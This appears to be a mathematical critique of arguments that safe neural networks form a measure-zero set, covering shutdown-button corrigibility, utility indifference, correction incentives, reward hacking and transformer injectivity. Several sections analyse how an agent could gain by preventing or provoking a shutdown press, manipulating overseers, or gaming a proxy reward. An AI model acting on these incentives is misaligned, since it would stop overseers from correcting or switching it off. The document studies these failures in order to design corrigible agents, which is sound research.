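The exact requirement f(1) = 1 holds only on the line w + b = 1, which has zero area. Allowing an error of up to 0.01 in either direction widens the line into a strip of area 0.06. The strip's area is proportional to the tolerance, so any positive tolerance gives a positive area. Exactness matters for safety only if near misses are dangerous, and a patient who should get a dose of 1 will hardly be harmed by a dose of 1.005.

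The requirement that f(x) ≤ 1 for every real x is an inequality, but its safe set also has measure zero. Any sloping line exceeds 1 somewhere, so w must be 0. Raising the limit to 1.01 doesn't help, because a sloping line exceeds that as well. But if x is limited to values between −M and M, the condition becomes b + M|w| ≤ 1, and the safe set has positive area. For M of at least 1.5, it is a triangle of area 9/M inside the square.

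For the same reason, the proof for language models needs a limit on prompt length. Without one, there are infinitely many distances r_x, and they may have no positive lower bound even though each is positive. In that case, the safe set may or may not have measure zero.

The zero in the last row of the table comes from using a dosing network that can only compute straight lines. Suppose instead that f(x) = b + u·max(0, x) + v·max(0, −x), so that the graph can bend at x = 0. Then f(x) ≤ 1 for every real x exactly when b ≤ 1, u ≤ 0 and v ≤ 0. If all three weights range from −2 to 2, then ¾ × ½ × ½, or 18.75 per cent, of the networks are safe.

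### Exact indifference to a shutdown button

Some proposed safety properties seem to need an exact equality. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off. They study an agent that maximizes expected utility and has a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It should shut down after a press, and it should have no incentive to prevent a press or to cause one.

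Suppose the agent gets its normal utility if nobody presses the button and utility c for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent can gain by preventing a press if c is too low, and by causing one if c is too high. In their simplest model, they balance these two incentives by setting c equal to the highest utility the agent could get without a press.

How exact does the balance have to be? Say that the highest normal utility is 10, and that the programmers press the button half the time if the agent doesn't interfere. For a cost of 1, the agent can change the chance of a press to either 10 per cent or 90 per cent. The expected utilities are:

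- not interfering: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c
- preventing a press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c
- causing a press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c

Not interfering is best for every c between 7.75 and 10.25. If the penalty for interfering is 0.01, the range shrinks to between 9.9775 and 10.0025, and with no penalty, not interfering is best only at c = 10.

Exact indifference has measure zero in the space of utility functions, which is the space the theorems are about, but approximate indifference is enough when interfering would lose the agent some utility. Soares and colleagues make this point in a footnote and add that c must be closer to the exact value as that loss gets smaller. A very capable agent might find ways to manipulate people that lose it very little utility, which is the best reason to think that approximate indifference could be dangerous here.

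A fixed c also fails when the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery that raises its normal utility to 100, a shutdown value of 10 gives it a strong reason to protect itself. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a method called utility indifference, due to Stuart Armstrong, which adds a correction to the shutdown utility. For each first action a, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a],

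where U_N is the normal utility and U_S the shutdown utility. With this correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button.

The formula for f makes the equality hold for every choice of U_N and U_S. A designer can therefore build in the balance, even though a randomly chosen utility function would have probability zero of being balanced. A small error in f creates only a small incentive to interfere. If f is too high or too low by a constant e, the agent can gain at most |e| by changing the probability of a press, so it won't interfere if doing so otherwise lowers its expected utility by more than |e|.

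Utility indifference also fails in other ways, even when the balance is perfect. The agent will not give up any utility, however little, to make sure that the machines it builds also obey shutdown commands. It can also gain by arranging for the shutdown button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose a coin toss gives it utility 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected utility given no press is 10. The correction gives it the same utility when the button is pressed, so it expects 10 overall.

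A learning agent may approach indifference without ever reaching it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that designing a stably indifferent agent is still an unsolved problem. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms are safely interruptible, meaning that repeated interruptions do not distort what they learn, but the paper points out that this guarantee holds only in the limit.

### One reward function for every correction

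An exactness problem also arises if we want people to be able to correct an agent in several ways. Suppose an agent will end up at A, B or C, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. People plan to correct it by sending it to one of these places, but it can disable the correction and go to any of the three. It has no reason to disable a correction to A if neither B nor C has a higher reward. If we draw the three rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, the probability of this is one third.

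However, the agent will accept a correction to any of the three places only if all three have the same reward. These reward functions form a line in a three-dimensional space, so they have measure zero, and they give the agent no reason to prefer one place to another.

Now let the reward also depend on whether people corrected the agent, which gives six numbers. The agent strictly prefers to accept all three corrections if every corrected outcome has a higher reward than every uncorrected one. With six independent draws, this happens one time in 20. But such an agent would also provoke a correction if people were not planning one. To remove both incentives, each corrected outcome must have the same reward as the best uncorrected outcome, so this property also has measure zero. No reward function makes the agent strictly prefer leaving people alone in both situations.

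As with the button, a penalty for interfering allows some error in the rewards. If disabling or provoking a correction carries a penalty of κ, the reward of each corrected outcome only has to be within κ of that of the best uncorrected outcome. The set of reward functions that meet this condition has positive volume in the six-dimensional space.

### Replacing the equality with a preference

Several recent proposals avoid the need for exact balance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that the agent must not cause shutdown requests, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. In the button example, this leaves a one-sided condition, since any c above 10 removes the incentive to prevent a press, even if interference itself carries no penalty. The drawback, as Soares and colleagues warn, is that an agent that places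 a high value on shutdown might deliberately do harm so that people will switch it off.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps both requirements but changes what the agent is rewarded for. The agent can refuse updates to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. Each action is rewarded with the value it would have if the agent refused updates, whether or not it does. This makes the agent indifferent between refusing and accepting, so a bonus δ > 0 for accepting makes it prefer to accept.

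In Hudson's example, an agent heading for a target can take a detour to press a button that blocks shutdown requests. Suppose that the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 9 if the agent refuses requests, and that being willing to accept them adds a bonus of δ = 0.5. The direct route then earns 10.5 if the agent accepts requests and 10 if it refuses, and the detour earns 9.5 if it accepts and 9 if it refuses. The best option leads by 0.5, so errors of less than 0.25 in each value would not change the choice. The agent gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

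This avoids the conflict between the two incentives because Hudson computes the reward from the values of actions in the agent's environment, rather than using a fixed list of values for final outcomes. However, if the agent can block requests without losing any reward, it has no strict reason to avoid doing so, so Hudson advises making interference reduce the reward at least slightly. In simple gridworlds, standard training produced agents that resisted correction, while training on the transformed goals produced corrigible behaviour.

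*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes the agent strictly prefer deference. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five parts: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights must decrease in that order and satisfy three further strict inequalities. If task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the constant for irreversible effects is −1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all these conditions. Every set of weights within 0.1 of these also satisfies them, so the conditions are open.

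Nayebi also bounds the probability of a safety failure when the learned utility and the agent's planning are imperfect. In the one-step version, the bound is Cε, where ε combines the two kinds of error and C depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, C is 7/3, so a total error of 0.03 gives a bound of 7 per cent.

The weights in Nayebi's sum are five numbers in a utility function, and Hudson's δ is a number in a reward function, so none of them are weights of a neural network. Turning any of these results into a statement about weight space would require a map from network weights to the goals they produce, which none of these proposals provides.

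### Proxy rewards that cannot be hacked

Reward hacking happens when an agent pursues an imperfect proxy for what people want and does badly by the true standard. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that if the available policies include an open set, an unhackable pair must rank all the available policies identically, unless one of the rewards rates every policy equally.

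A policy's total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. Given two linear functions, from any point inside an open set there is a small step that increases one and decreases the other, unless both increase in the same direction or one of them is constant.

In an environment with s states and a actions, a reward function's ranking of policies depends on d = s(a − 1) numbers. A pair of reward functions therefore involves 2d numbers, but an unhackable pair has only d + 1 degrees of freedom, because one reward function takes d numbers and the other is a multiple of it. With ten states and three actions, unhackable pairs have 21 dimensions out of 40. Whenever d is at least 2, unhackable pairs have measure zero in the space of pairs of reward functions.

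The result also holds for nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still contain open sets. With finitely many policies, however, there are always unhackable pairs of reward functions that rank the policies differently, with neither function treating all policies as equal. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that values each room at 1 is unhackable if the robot chooses which rooms to clean.

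That example depends on ties. If the proxy assigns the attic 1.01, it ranks the attic above the bedroom, although the bedroom is worth more. In general, if two rewards form an unhackable pair but rank a finite set of policies differently, one reward ties two policies that the other ranks strictly. A tie requires two values to be equal, so these pairs also have measure zero. The set of proxies that give the same strict ranking as the true reward has positive volume. For example, a proxy that assigns the rooms 1.1, 1.4 and 2.1 ranks all eight combinations of rooms correctly.

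If the robot can randomize, even this proxy is hackable. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.7, earns a proxy reward of 0.77 and a true reward of 0.70. Cleaning only the bedroom, with probability 0.5, earns a proxy reward of 0.70 and a true reward of 0.75. Switching from the bedroom policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, though by only 0.05. The proxy's errors add up to 0.3, so no policy change that improves the proxy reward can lose more than 0.3 of true reward.

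Skalse and colleagues suggest an approximate definition that counts a reversal as hacking only if the loss in true reward exceeds some ε. If the proxy is wrong by at most e at each step, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, then a policy's total is wrong by at most e/(1 − γ). Choosing between two policies by the proxy therefore loses at most 2e/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 for γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01. So for any positive ε, the acceptable proxies include a region of positive volume around the true reward.

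This guarantee is still demanding because it requires the proxy to be accurate in every situation, including ones the agent rarely meets. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test, which counts a proxy as hackable if optimizing it leads to less true reward than a base policy gets. The proxy can then be badly wrong in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and proves that its own method yields proxies that are not hackable in this sense.

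None of these results gives the share of trained networks that are unsafe. Hackability means that switching from one policy to another can, for at least one pair of policies, raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

### Arguments that prove too much

Training can land in a null set, since it always ends at a single weight setting and every single setting is null. Exact forms of bad behaviour are also null. For example, the dosing networks that give exactly twice the tolerable dose at x = 1 form a line in the square.

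A weight stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, so a network with n such weights has at most 65,536ⁿ possible settings. This set is finite and therefore has measure zero in Rⁿ, yet it contains every n-weight network that can be stored in that format.

A defender of the measure-zero argument can reply that we specify the safe set before training, but not the final weights. The reply is fair if the weights are drawn at random from a distribution with a density. But the conclusion then depends on how training distributes the weights, which we can't learn from the size of the safe set.

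A similar absurdity arises in function space. Petersen and colleagues show that if we limit the size of a network's weights, the functions that one architecture can compute on a closed and bounded set of inputs form a compact set in the space of continuous functions. Limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on cover all possible weights, so all the functions the architecture can compute form a countable union of compact sets. Hunt and colleagues proved that compact sets in this space are shy and nowhere dense, so the union is shy and meager.

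So all the functions that a fixed architecture can compute, safe and unsafe together, are negligible among continuous functions in both senses. If a network could be shown to be unsafe because safe functions are negligible, the same reasoning would show that the network will not compute any function it can compute.

Allowing networks of any size doesn't remove the problem. There are only countably many feedforward architectures with a given activation function, so the set of all functions they compute is still shy and meager. In his function-space argument, Yao starts from the claim that smooth functions with dense failure points have "measure 1", without specifying the measure. He then extends this claim to large random networks on the grounds that they can approximate any smooth function.

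The graph of a ReLU network on [0, 1] consists of finitely many straight pieces, so the network has a derivative at all but finitely many points, however large it is. But the same reasoning would show that large ReLU networks have no derivative anywhere. That property is generic among continuous functions on [0, 1], by both category and prevalence, and ReLU networks can approximate any of these functions as closely as we like.

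## Does the published measure-zero proof succeed?

The proof in *The Alignment Trap* fails, and a simple counterexample shows that the theorem is false. The theorem is about "robustly ε-safe" ReLU networks, and the paper gives a short proof sketch and a longer proof in an appendix.

### What "robustly safe" means

The paper calls a network ε-robustly safe if, for every input x and every input x′ within ε of x, the output at x′ is not catastrophic. The value of ε has no effect because x already ranges over all inputs, so checking its neighbours adds no new ones. The definition therefore requires that no input produce a catastrophic output.

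The appendix defines safety differently. It counts a network as safe if its margin M(w) is at least ε, where M(w) is the smallest distance from any input to the decision boundary, where the network's output changes from safe to unsafe. But an input on the boundary is at distance zero from it, so the margin is zero whenever the boundary passes through the input space. Only networks that are safe on every input or unsafe on every input can have a positive margin, so a network that is catastrophic on every input can count as safe.

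A more sensible margin is the gap between the worst output and the limit. For the dosing network f(x) = wx + b, that is 1 minus the highest dose for inputs in [0, 1]. The appendix relies only on its margin being continuous and having a gradient that is usually nonzero. The dosing margin has both properties, so it is a fair test of the appendix's reasoning.

### The sketch and the appendix

The sketch starts from the observation that a lower-dimensional surface separates the safe weights from the unsafe ones. The next step is the claim that a small change can always move a safe network across this surface, so the safe set has no interior "and thus has measure zero". The last inference is invalid, since a fat Cantor set has no interior but has positive measure. The claim about small changes is also false, because a small change can cross the surface only from a point close to it. A disc, for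 example, has many points that are not close to its edge.

The appendix relies on the Lebesgue density theorem. A point is a density point of a set if the set fills a proportion of the ball around it that tends to 1 as the ball shrinks. The theorem says that almost every point of a measurable set with positive volume is a density point of it. The appendix therefore assumes that the safe set has a density point w₀ and tries to derive a contradiction. It moves the weights a small distance α in the direction that reduces the margin fastest:

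M(w₀ − α∇M) ≈ M(w₀) − α‖∇M‖²

If M(w₀) equals ε, any small step brings the margin below ε. If M(w₀) is greater than ε, the appendix asserts that some α still brings the margin below ε, and concludes that every ball around w₀, however small, contains an unsafe network.

That conclusion contradicts the continuity of M, which the appendix has just stated. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the dosing network has w = 0.2 and b = 0.3. Its highest dose is 0.5, so its margin is 0.5. The squared length of the gradient is 2, so the margin after the step is 0.5 − 2α. This is below 0.1 only if α is more than 0.2. Such a step moves the weights by more than 0.28. Every network within 0.28 of the starting point is safe, so the starting point is a density point of the safe set.

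Even finding an unsafe network in every ball would not have been enough, because whether a point is a density point of a set depends on what proportion of each small ball around it the set fills. For example, if we remove from the plane every point whose coordinates are both rational, every ball around a remaining point contains removed points. But the removed points have zero area, so the remaining points still fill 100 per cent of the ball's area.

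The argument does work for networks whose margin is exactly ε, provided the margin's gradient exists there and is nonzero. Near such a network, the safe set is approximately a half-space and fills about half of a small ball, so the network is not a density point of the safe set. This proves that the set of these boundary networks has measure zero, but the safe set itself could still have any volume.

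If the appendix were right, the same reasoning would apply to unsafe networks. We could start from a margin below ε, step in the direction that increases the margin, and claim that an arbitrarily small step takes it above ε. The unsafe set would then also have measure zero. But the safe and unsafe sets together make up all of weight space, so they cannot both have measure zero.

### A counterexample

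A ReLU network of any depth with k units in its last hidden layer has output b + v₁h₁ + … + vₖhₖ, where each hᵢ is the value of one of those units and is never negative. We call an output above 1 catastrophic. If b is below 1 and every vᵢ is negative, the output stays below 1 on every input, whatever the weights in the earlier layers. These conditions are strict inequalities, so they define an open set of parameters with positive volume.

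If the weights are independent draws from distributions centred on zero, each v is negative half the time and b is below 1 at least half the time, so at least one network in 2ᵏ⁺¹ is perfectly safe. This lower bound is one in 2,048 for k = 10 but only about 10⁻³⁰¹ for k = 1,000. The counterexample therefore refutes the strong form of the rarity premise but does not settle the weak form.

Some safe networks have nontrivial behaviour. If the earlier layers can compute a function g, one unit can compute max(0, b − g(x)). Subtracting this from b gives g(x) capped at b.

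*The Alignment Trap* also has an "inheritance" theorem meant to extend its results from perfect safety to safety within a tolerance ε. The proof relies on a stricter tolerance δ < ε, for which the safe set is supposedly null, and on the claim that the ε-safe networks are a subset of the δ-safe ones. The inclusion goes the other way, because every network that meets the stricter standard also meets the looser one. The ε-safe set can therefore have positive volume even if the δ-safe set is null, just as the line of dosing networks with f(1) = 1 is null but lies inside the strip where f(1) is within 0.01 of 1.

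The paper's simulation found 186 safe policies out of 50,000, which counts against the measure-zero results, although the caption presents it as support for them. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of safe policies is about 0.32 to 0.43 per cent. The simulation could not have confirmed measure zero, because even if it had found no safe policies, a true share as high as 0.006 per cent would still have been plausible.

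### Paths that miss thin sets

A companion theorem, the "Topological Alignment Trap", concludes that training paths almost surely never touch the safe set. It draws on transversality, the part of geometry that describes how curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts typically meet. In three dimensions, a small nudge is usually enough to make a path miss a curve it had met, but not a surface it had crossed. More generally, a path in Rⁿ typically misses a set of dimension k if k + 1 < n, which means that the set's codimension, n − k, is greater than one.

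The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The safe set has Hausdorff dimension below n − 1. (For smooth curves and surfaces, this is the ordinary dimension.)
- The starting weights come from a law with a density.
- Almost every training path that starts outside the safe set stays outside it.

The last assumption is nearly the whole conclusion. The proof only has to add that training almost surely starts outside the safe set, which follows directly from the other two assumptions.

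Even a correct measure-zero theorem would not establish the assumption about dimension. The dosing networks with f(1) = 1 form a line in the plane, which has measure zero but codimension one. The gradient step from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the earlier example crosses this line at (½, ½), and any step close to it also crosses the line. The paper justifies the assumption on the grounds that many simultaneous safety constraints confine the safe weights to a low-dimensional surface. Independent equations reduce the dimension, but inequalities need not. For example, two million inequalities define a cube in a million-dimensional space, and the cube still has a million dimensions.

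The paper cites Thom's transversality theorem to support its assumption about paths. That theorem concerns nearly all maps in a space of maps, or in a family varied enough to push the path in every direction. A training path is not chosen freely from such a family, because the loss and the training procedure determine it once the starting weights are fixed. Engineers also choose the loss to steer the path toward a particular result.

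Random starting weights provide some of the required freedom. Suppose the loss is smooth and the weights follow its gradient continuously for a finite time. Then the starting points whose paths meet a set of dimension k form a set of dimension at most k + 1. If k < n − 1, this set of starting points has measure zero, so the theorem holds for this kind of training without assuming its conclusion.

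But training can get as close as we like to a set without ever reaching it. In the example where the dosing network learns the line 2x, continuous training from almost every start converges to the point (2, 0), which has codimension two, but never reaches it. The doses soon differ from 2x by less than any tolerance we choose.

### The PAC-Bayes version

The paper restates the impossibility in terms of PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a learner that picks its network at random. Let P be a distribution over networks fixed before seeing the data, called the prior, and let Q be the distribution the learner uses afterwards, called the posterior. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. A standard PAC-Bayes bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent training examples, every Q satisfies

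expected risk ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

for errors measured between 0 and 1.

One step of the paper's argument is correct. If KL(Q‖P) is finite, the posterior Q assigns probability zero to every set that has probability zero under the prior P. Otherwise the ratio of densities would be infinite on a set with positive probability under Q, which would make the divergence infinite. So if the safe set had probability zero under the prior, a network drawn from any posterior with finite divergence would be safe with probability zero.

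The paper is also wrong that a finite dataset forces the divergence to be finite. The bound limits the risk when the divergence is small, but it doesn't rule out a posterior with infinite divergence, for which it gives no limit. Ordinary training with a fixed random seed returns one network, so its posterior puts all its probability on a single point. The divergence of that posterior from a Gaussian prior is infinite, however small the dataset is.

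The sketch of the argument has another gap, because it infers an infinite divergence from a prior probability that is only close to zero. If the safe set has prior probability p > 0, a posterior can put all its probability there with a divergence of only ln(1/p). For the 0.372 per cent in the simulation, that is 5.6 nats, or about 8 bits. Even if only one of the 2^(2^m) yes-or-no functions of m inputs is safe and the prior is uniform over them, the divergence is 2ᵐ bits, which is 128 bits for m = 7.

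The resulting lower bound on risk also needs a number ε_min > 0 such that every network outside the safe set has at least that much catastrophic risk. No such number exists for the dosing network. With w = 1 and b = t, where t is small and positive, it gives an overdose only when x is above 1 − t. If x is uniform on [0, 1], that happens with probability t, which can be as small as we like.

### Whitney's theorem and "measure 1"

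In the function-space paper, Yao argues from singularity theory that generic smooth functions have dense catastrophic singularities, and that any system able to approximate such functions must reproduce these singularities. The theory's founding result is Hassler Whitney's 1955 theorem about smooth maps from the plane to itself. A singularity of such a map is a point where its derivative is not invertible, so the map flattens at least one direction there. Whitney proved that an arbitrarily small change to any such map can leave it with no singularities except folds and cusps.

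The map (x, y) → (x², y) has folds along the line x = 0 and no other singularities. The map (x, y) → (x³ + xy, y) is singular along the parabola y = −3x², with a cusp at the origin and folds at every other point of the parabola. In general, Whitney's folds lie along smooth curves and his cusps are isolated points. The singularities of a generic map therefore have measure zero and are nowhere dense in the plane, whereas Yao's argument works only if the opposite is true.

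We can also rule out dense singularities directly. The determinant of the derivative is continuous, so its zeros form a closed set. A closed set that is dense in the plane is the whole plane, so a smooth map with dense singularities would be singular everywhere. By Whitney's theorem, a tiny change to the map would remove this defect.

The theorem also could not supply the measure missing from Yao's "measure 1" claim, because Whitney's sense of "generic" is topological. A singularity is not a failure in the safety sense either. The fold map above is continuous even at its singularities, and "catastrophe" comes from René Thom's theory of sudden jumps between equilibria, where the term does not mean harm.

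For ReLU networks, Yao counts the inputs that lie close to a point where some unit switches on or off. In an example with 100 units and two inputs, he estimates that 43 per cent of the input space is within 0.01 of such a point, and he calls all of it catastrophically unstable. But the output does not jump when a unit switches; only its slope changes. A ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest rate at which its output can change with its input. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) is about calculating that rate. If the rate is 2, moving an input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.02, even if a unit switches on the way.

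The paper's formula for large networks also depends on distance in the wrong way. For networks with two inputs, it puts the share of points within a distance δ of a switching line at no less than 1 − exp(−0.347C/δ), where C is the network's complexity, so the share rises towards 1 as δ shrinks. The units in a single hidden layer of 100, for example, switch along at most 100 straight lines. Within a disc of radius 1, the points less than 0.001 from any one line have an area of at most 0.004. All 100 lines together therefore account for at most 0.4 of the disc's area of π, or 13 per cent, whereas the formula gives practically 100 per cent.

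Yao derives a maximum safe complexity of about 0.00003 from this formula and measures the complexity of real networks by their number of parameters. A network with a single parameter would therefore exceed the limit by a factor of tens of thousands.

Yao has better evidence of fragility in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. These are common in practice, but they concern how one network responds to changes in its input, whereas the measure-zero theorem is about how many weight settings are safe.

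### Citations and formal checking

*The Alignment Trap* states that formal verification of its core theorems in the proof checker Lean 4 is in progress. The ReLU theorem is false as stated in the paper, so Lean cannot verify a faithful formalization of it. Lean could easily verify the theorem about training paths, since its main assumption is nearly its conclusion, but this would give no reason to believe the assumption.

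*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that alignment fails when a system's values are specified once and then closed to revision. It lists the measure-zero result among those Yao proved. It also cites his proof that verifying safety is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. That proof does not depend on the faulty one.

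However, the limits on certifying safety in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) leave open how much of weight space is safe. A property can be very common and still almost impossible to certify. For example, more than 99.9% of n-bit strings cannot be compressed by more than ten bits, but by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, any sound formal system can prove this for only finitely many strings.

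### A version that can be proved

A sound proof that a set of networks has measure zero usually finds an equation that every network in the set must satisfy. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) divides the joint space of inputs and weights into regions according to which units are on. It proves that the boundaries between these regions have measure zero by showing that they lie where non-constant polynomials equal zero. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* proves that the set of networks not in "general position" has measure zero, using the fact that a randomly placed hyperplane has probability zero of containing a given line or other flat subspace.

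Safety supplies an equation of this kind if we demand perfect safety on an unlimited range of inputs. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input,

f(x) = b + u₁ max(0, w₁x + c₁) + … + uₖ max(0, wₖx + cₖ),

and call it safe if its output stays between 0 and 1 for every real x. When x is large and positive, only the units with positive w are on, so the graph is a straight line whose slope is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over those units. When x is large and negative, the slope is the same sum over the units with negative w. A sloping line eventually leaves any finite range, so both slopes must be exactly zero.

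Outside the null set where some w is zero, at least one of the two sums contains a unit. That sum is a non-constant polynomial in the weights, so the set of weights where it equals zero is null. There are finitely many ways to choose the signs of the w's, so the whole safe set is null. The result extends to networks with several inputs because we can apply the argument along a single line through the input space. If the w's have both signs, the weights must satisfy two equations, and that part of the safe set has codimension above one, as the theorem about training paths assumes.

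This is roughly the strongest claim of the kind that *The Alignment Trap* makes, but it no longer holds if the network has a second hidden layer. If every weight from the first hidden layer to the second is negative, each unit in the second layer stays between zero and its own bias, or at zero if the bias is negative. The output is then bounded on every input. If the output bias is also near ½ and the output weights are small enough, the output stays between 0 and 1. All these conditions hold on an open set of weight settings. Engineers can also clip the output of any network to the permitted range, which makes every weight setting safe in this sense.

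As with the straight-line dosing network, the claim also fails once the inputs have a limit, as pixel values and sensor readings do.

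## Does "almost every" survive a finite training run?

In exact arithmetic, a finite run of ordinary gradient steps almost surely misses any null set fixed in advance. This needs a proof because, although a random starting point misses the null set with probability one, training then moves the weights, and a badly behaved training map could move them into the set from every starting point. The most careful proof is in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a trained language model almost surely gives different internal states to different prompts. That property has little to do with safety, but the same reasoning applies to any safety property that requires the weights to satisfy an exact equation of the right kind.

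### Different prompts, different states

A decoder-only transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden state and updates the list layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads let a token's state use information from the states of earlier tokens. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final state, written r(s; θ), where s is the prompt and θ the weights. Two different prompts collide if their values of r are exactly equal, and the model is injective if no two prompts collide.

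The proof relies on real-analytic functions, which equal the sum of a power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions, and quotients whose denominator is never zero. Nikolaou and colleagues check the parts of a transformer one by one and conclude that, for every prompt, r(s; θ) is an analytic function of the weights. This requires an analytic activation function, such as GELU. ReLU, which GELU resembles, is not analytic because it has a corner at zero.

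If an analytic function on Rⁿ is zero on a set of positive volume, it is zero everywhere. For two prompts s and t, let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)‖².

This function is analytic, and it is zero exactly when the prompts collide. So either the prompts collide for every weight setting, or the weights at which they collide form a null set. A single weight setting that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility.

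Such a setting is easy to find. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can set all the weights in the layers to zero, so that each token's initial vector passes through unchanged, and give the two tokens different vectors. If the prompts have different lengths, we can keep the layer weights at zero and give the two final positions different position vectors. If the prompts differ only at some earlier token, we can set one attention head so that the last token draws almost entirely on the first position where they differ.

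With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights at which at least one pair collides also form a null set. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the hidden states at every layer and adds that the weights without collisions form an open dense set. The weights with collisions are therefore negligible in both measure and category. The same is true of the zeros of any analytic function that is not zero everywhere, because these zeros form a closed null set, and a closed null set is nowhere dense.

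### Why a gradient step keeps the density

Consider the dosing network f(x) = wx + b, trained on output 0 at x = 0 and output ½ at x = 1 with learning rate ½. One gradient step gives

w_new = ½w − ½b + ¼
b_new = −½w + ¼

This map multiplies every area by ¼. If the starting weights are uniform over the square from −1 to 1, which has area 4, after one step they are uniform over a parallelogram of area 1. After thirty steps the area is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is still positive, so the weights have a density, and the probability that they lie on any particular line is zero.

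A transformer's gradient step is not linear, so the factor by which it changes volume varies from place to place. At θ the factor is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant,

det(I − η∇²L(θ)),

where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the step can stretch or squeeze a small region but cannot flatten it. The danger is that the determinant might be zero throughout a region of positive volume.

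Since the loss is analytic, so is the determinant, and its zeros have measure zero unless it is zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues evaluate it at the point where all the weights are zero. There the model gives each of the n tokens in its vocabulary probability 1/n, and the determinant is (1 − η²‖u‖²)ᵈ, where η is the learning rate, d is the length of the hidden state, and u is the difference between the uniform prediction and the target probabilities. The norm ‖u‖ is largest when only one token is correct, and even then it is √(1 − 1/n), which is less than 1. The determinant at this point is therefore positive for every learning rate between 0 and 1.

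It remains to show that a step cannot move a positive share of starting points into a null set. Outside the zeros of the determinant, countably many small regions cover weight space, and the step is invertible on each. Within each region, the points that the step sends into a given null set also form a null set. The union of these countably many sets is null, even after adding the zeros of the determinant. So if the weights have a density before the step, they have one after it. By induction, the same holds after any finite number of steps, so the trained model is injective with probability one.

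The result also covers stochastic gradient descent, even if an adversary picks each batch after looking at the weights. There are finitely many possible batches, so the set of starting points from which some batch leads into the null set is also null.

*The Alignment Trap* assumes that training paths which start outside the safe set stay outside it. For gradient descent on an analytic loss, we can prove something close to this. In a finite number of discrete steps, training almost surely never lands on even a set of codimension one, such as the line w + b = 1, though a step may jump over it.

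### Missing a safe set by very little

The sound version of the argument that training misses the safe set assumes that every safe network must satisfy an equation g(θ) = 0, where g is analytic and not identically zero. Under the theorem's conditions, a finite training run then produces a safe network with probability zero.

A requirement of exactly equal treatment is of this kind. For example, a bank might want its model to give exactly the same approval probability to two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Each probability is an analytic function of the weights, and the two probabilities differ for some weight settings. A finite training run therefore almost surely leaves some difference between them.

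The theorem does not show how large that difference is. If the dosing network is safe only when f(x) = ½x exactly, the safe set is the single point (½, 0). After the thirty steps above, the network is safe with probability zero. Yet from every starting point in the square, the weights end up within 0.0032 of (½, 0), and no dose for x between 0 and 1 is wrong by more than 0.005.

A language model can predict the same next token for two prompts without having the same final state for both. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox to each. The three models they tested always predicted "dog" as the next token, but no two prompts had the same final state. The closest pair in Mistral-7B was 3.5 apart. Predicting the same most likely token is an open condition, so training can meet it even though training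 can't make the states exactly equal.

### What breaks the theorem

The argument requires an analytic activation function. All 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed meet this condition. With ReLU the argument can fail, because a ReLU network's function can be zero throughout a region without being zero everywhere. For example, a network that computes max(0, wx + c) returns 0 for every x in [0, 1] whenever w and c are negative, so all its inputs collide. The set of such weights has positive volume.

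The theorem also assumes finitely many prompts. For an infinite list, the weight settings that cause collisions would still have measure zero if each pair of prompts had a weight setting that separated it, because a countable union of measure-zero sets has measure zero. But the distances between states might have no positive lower bound.

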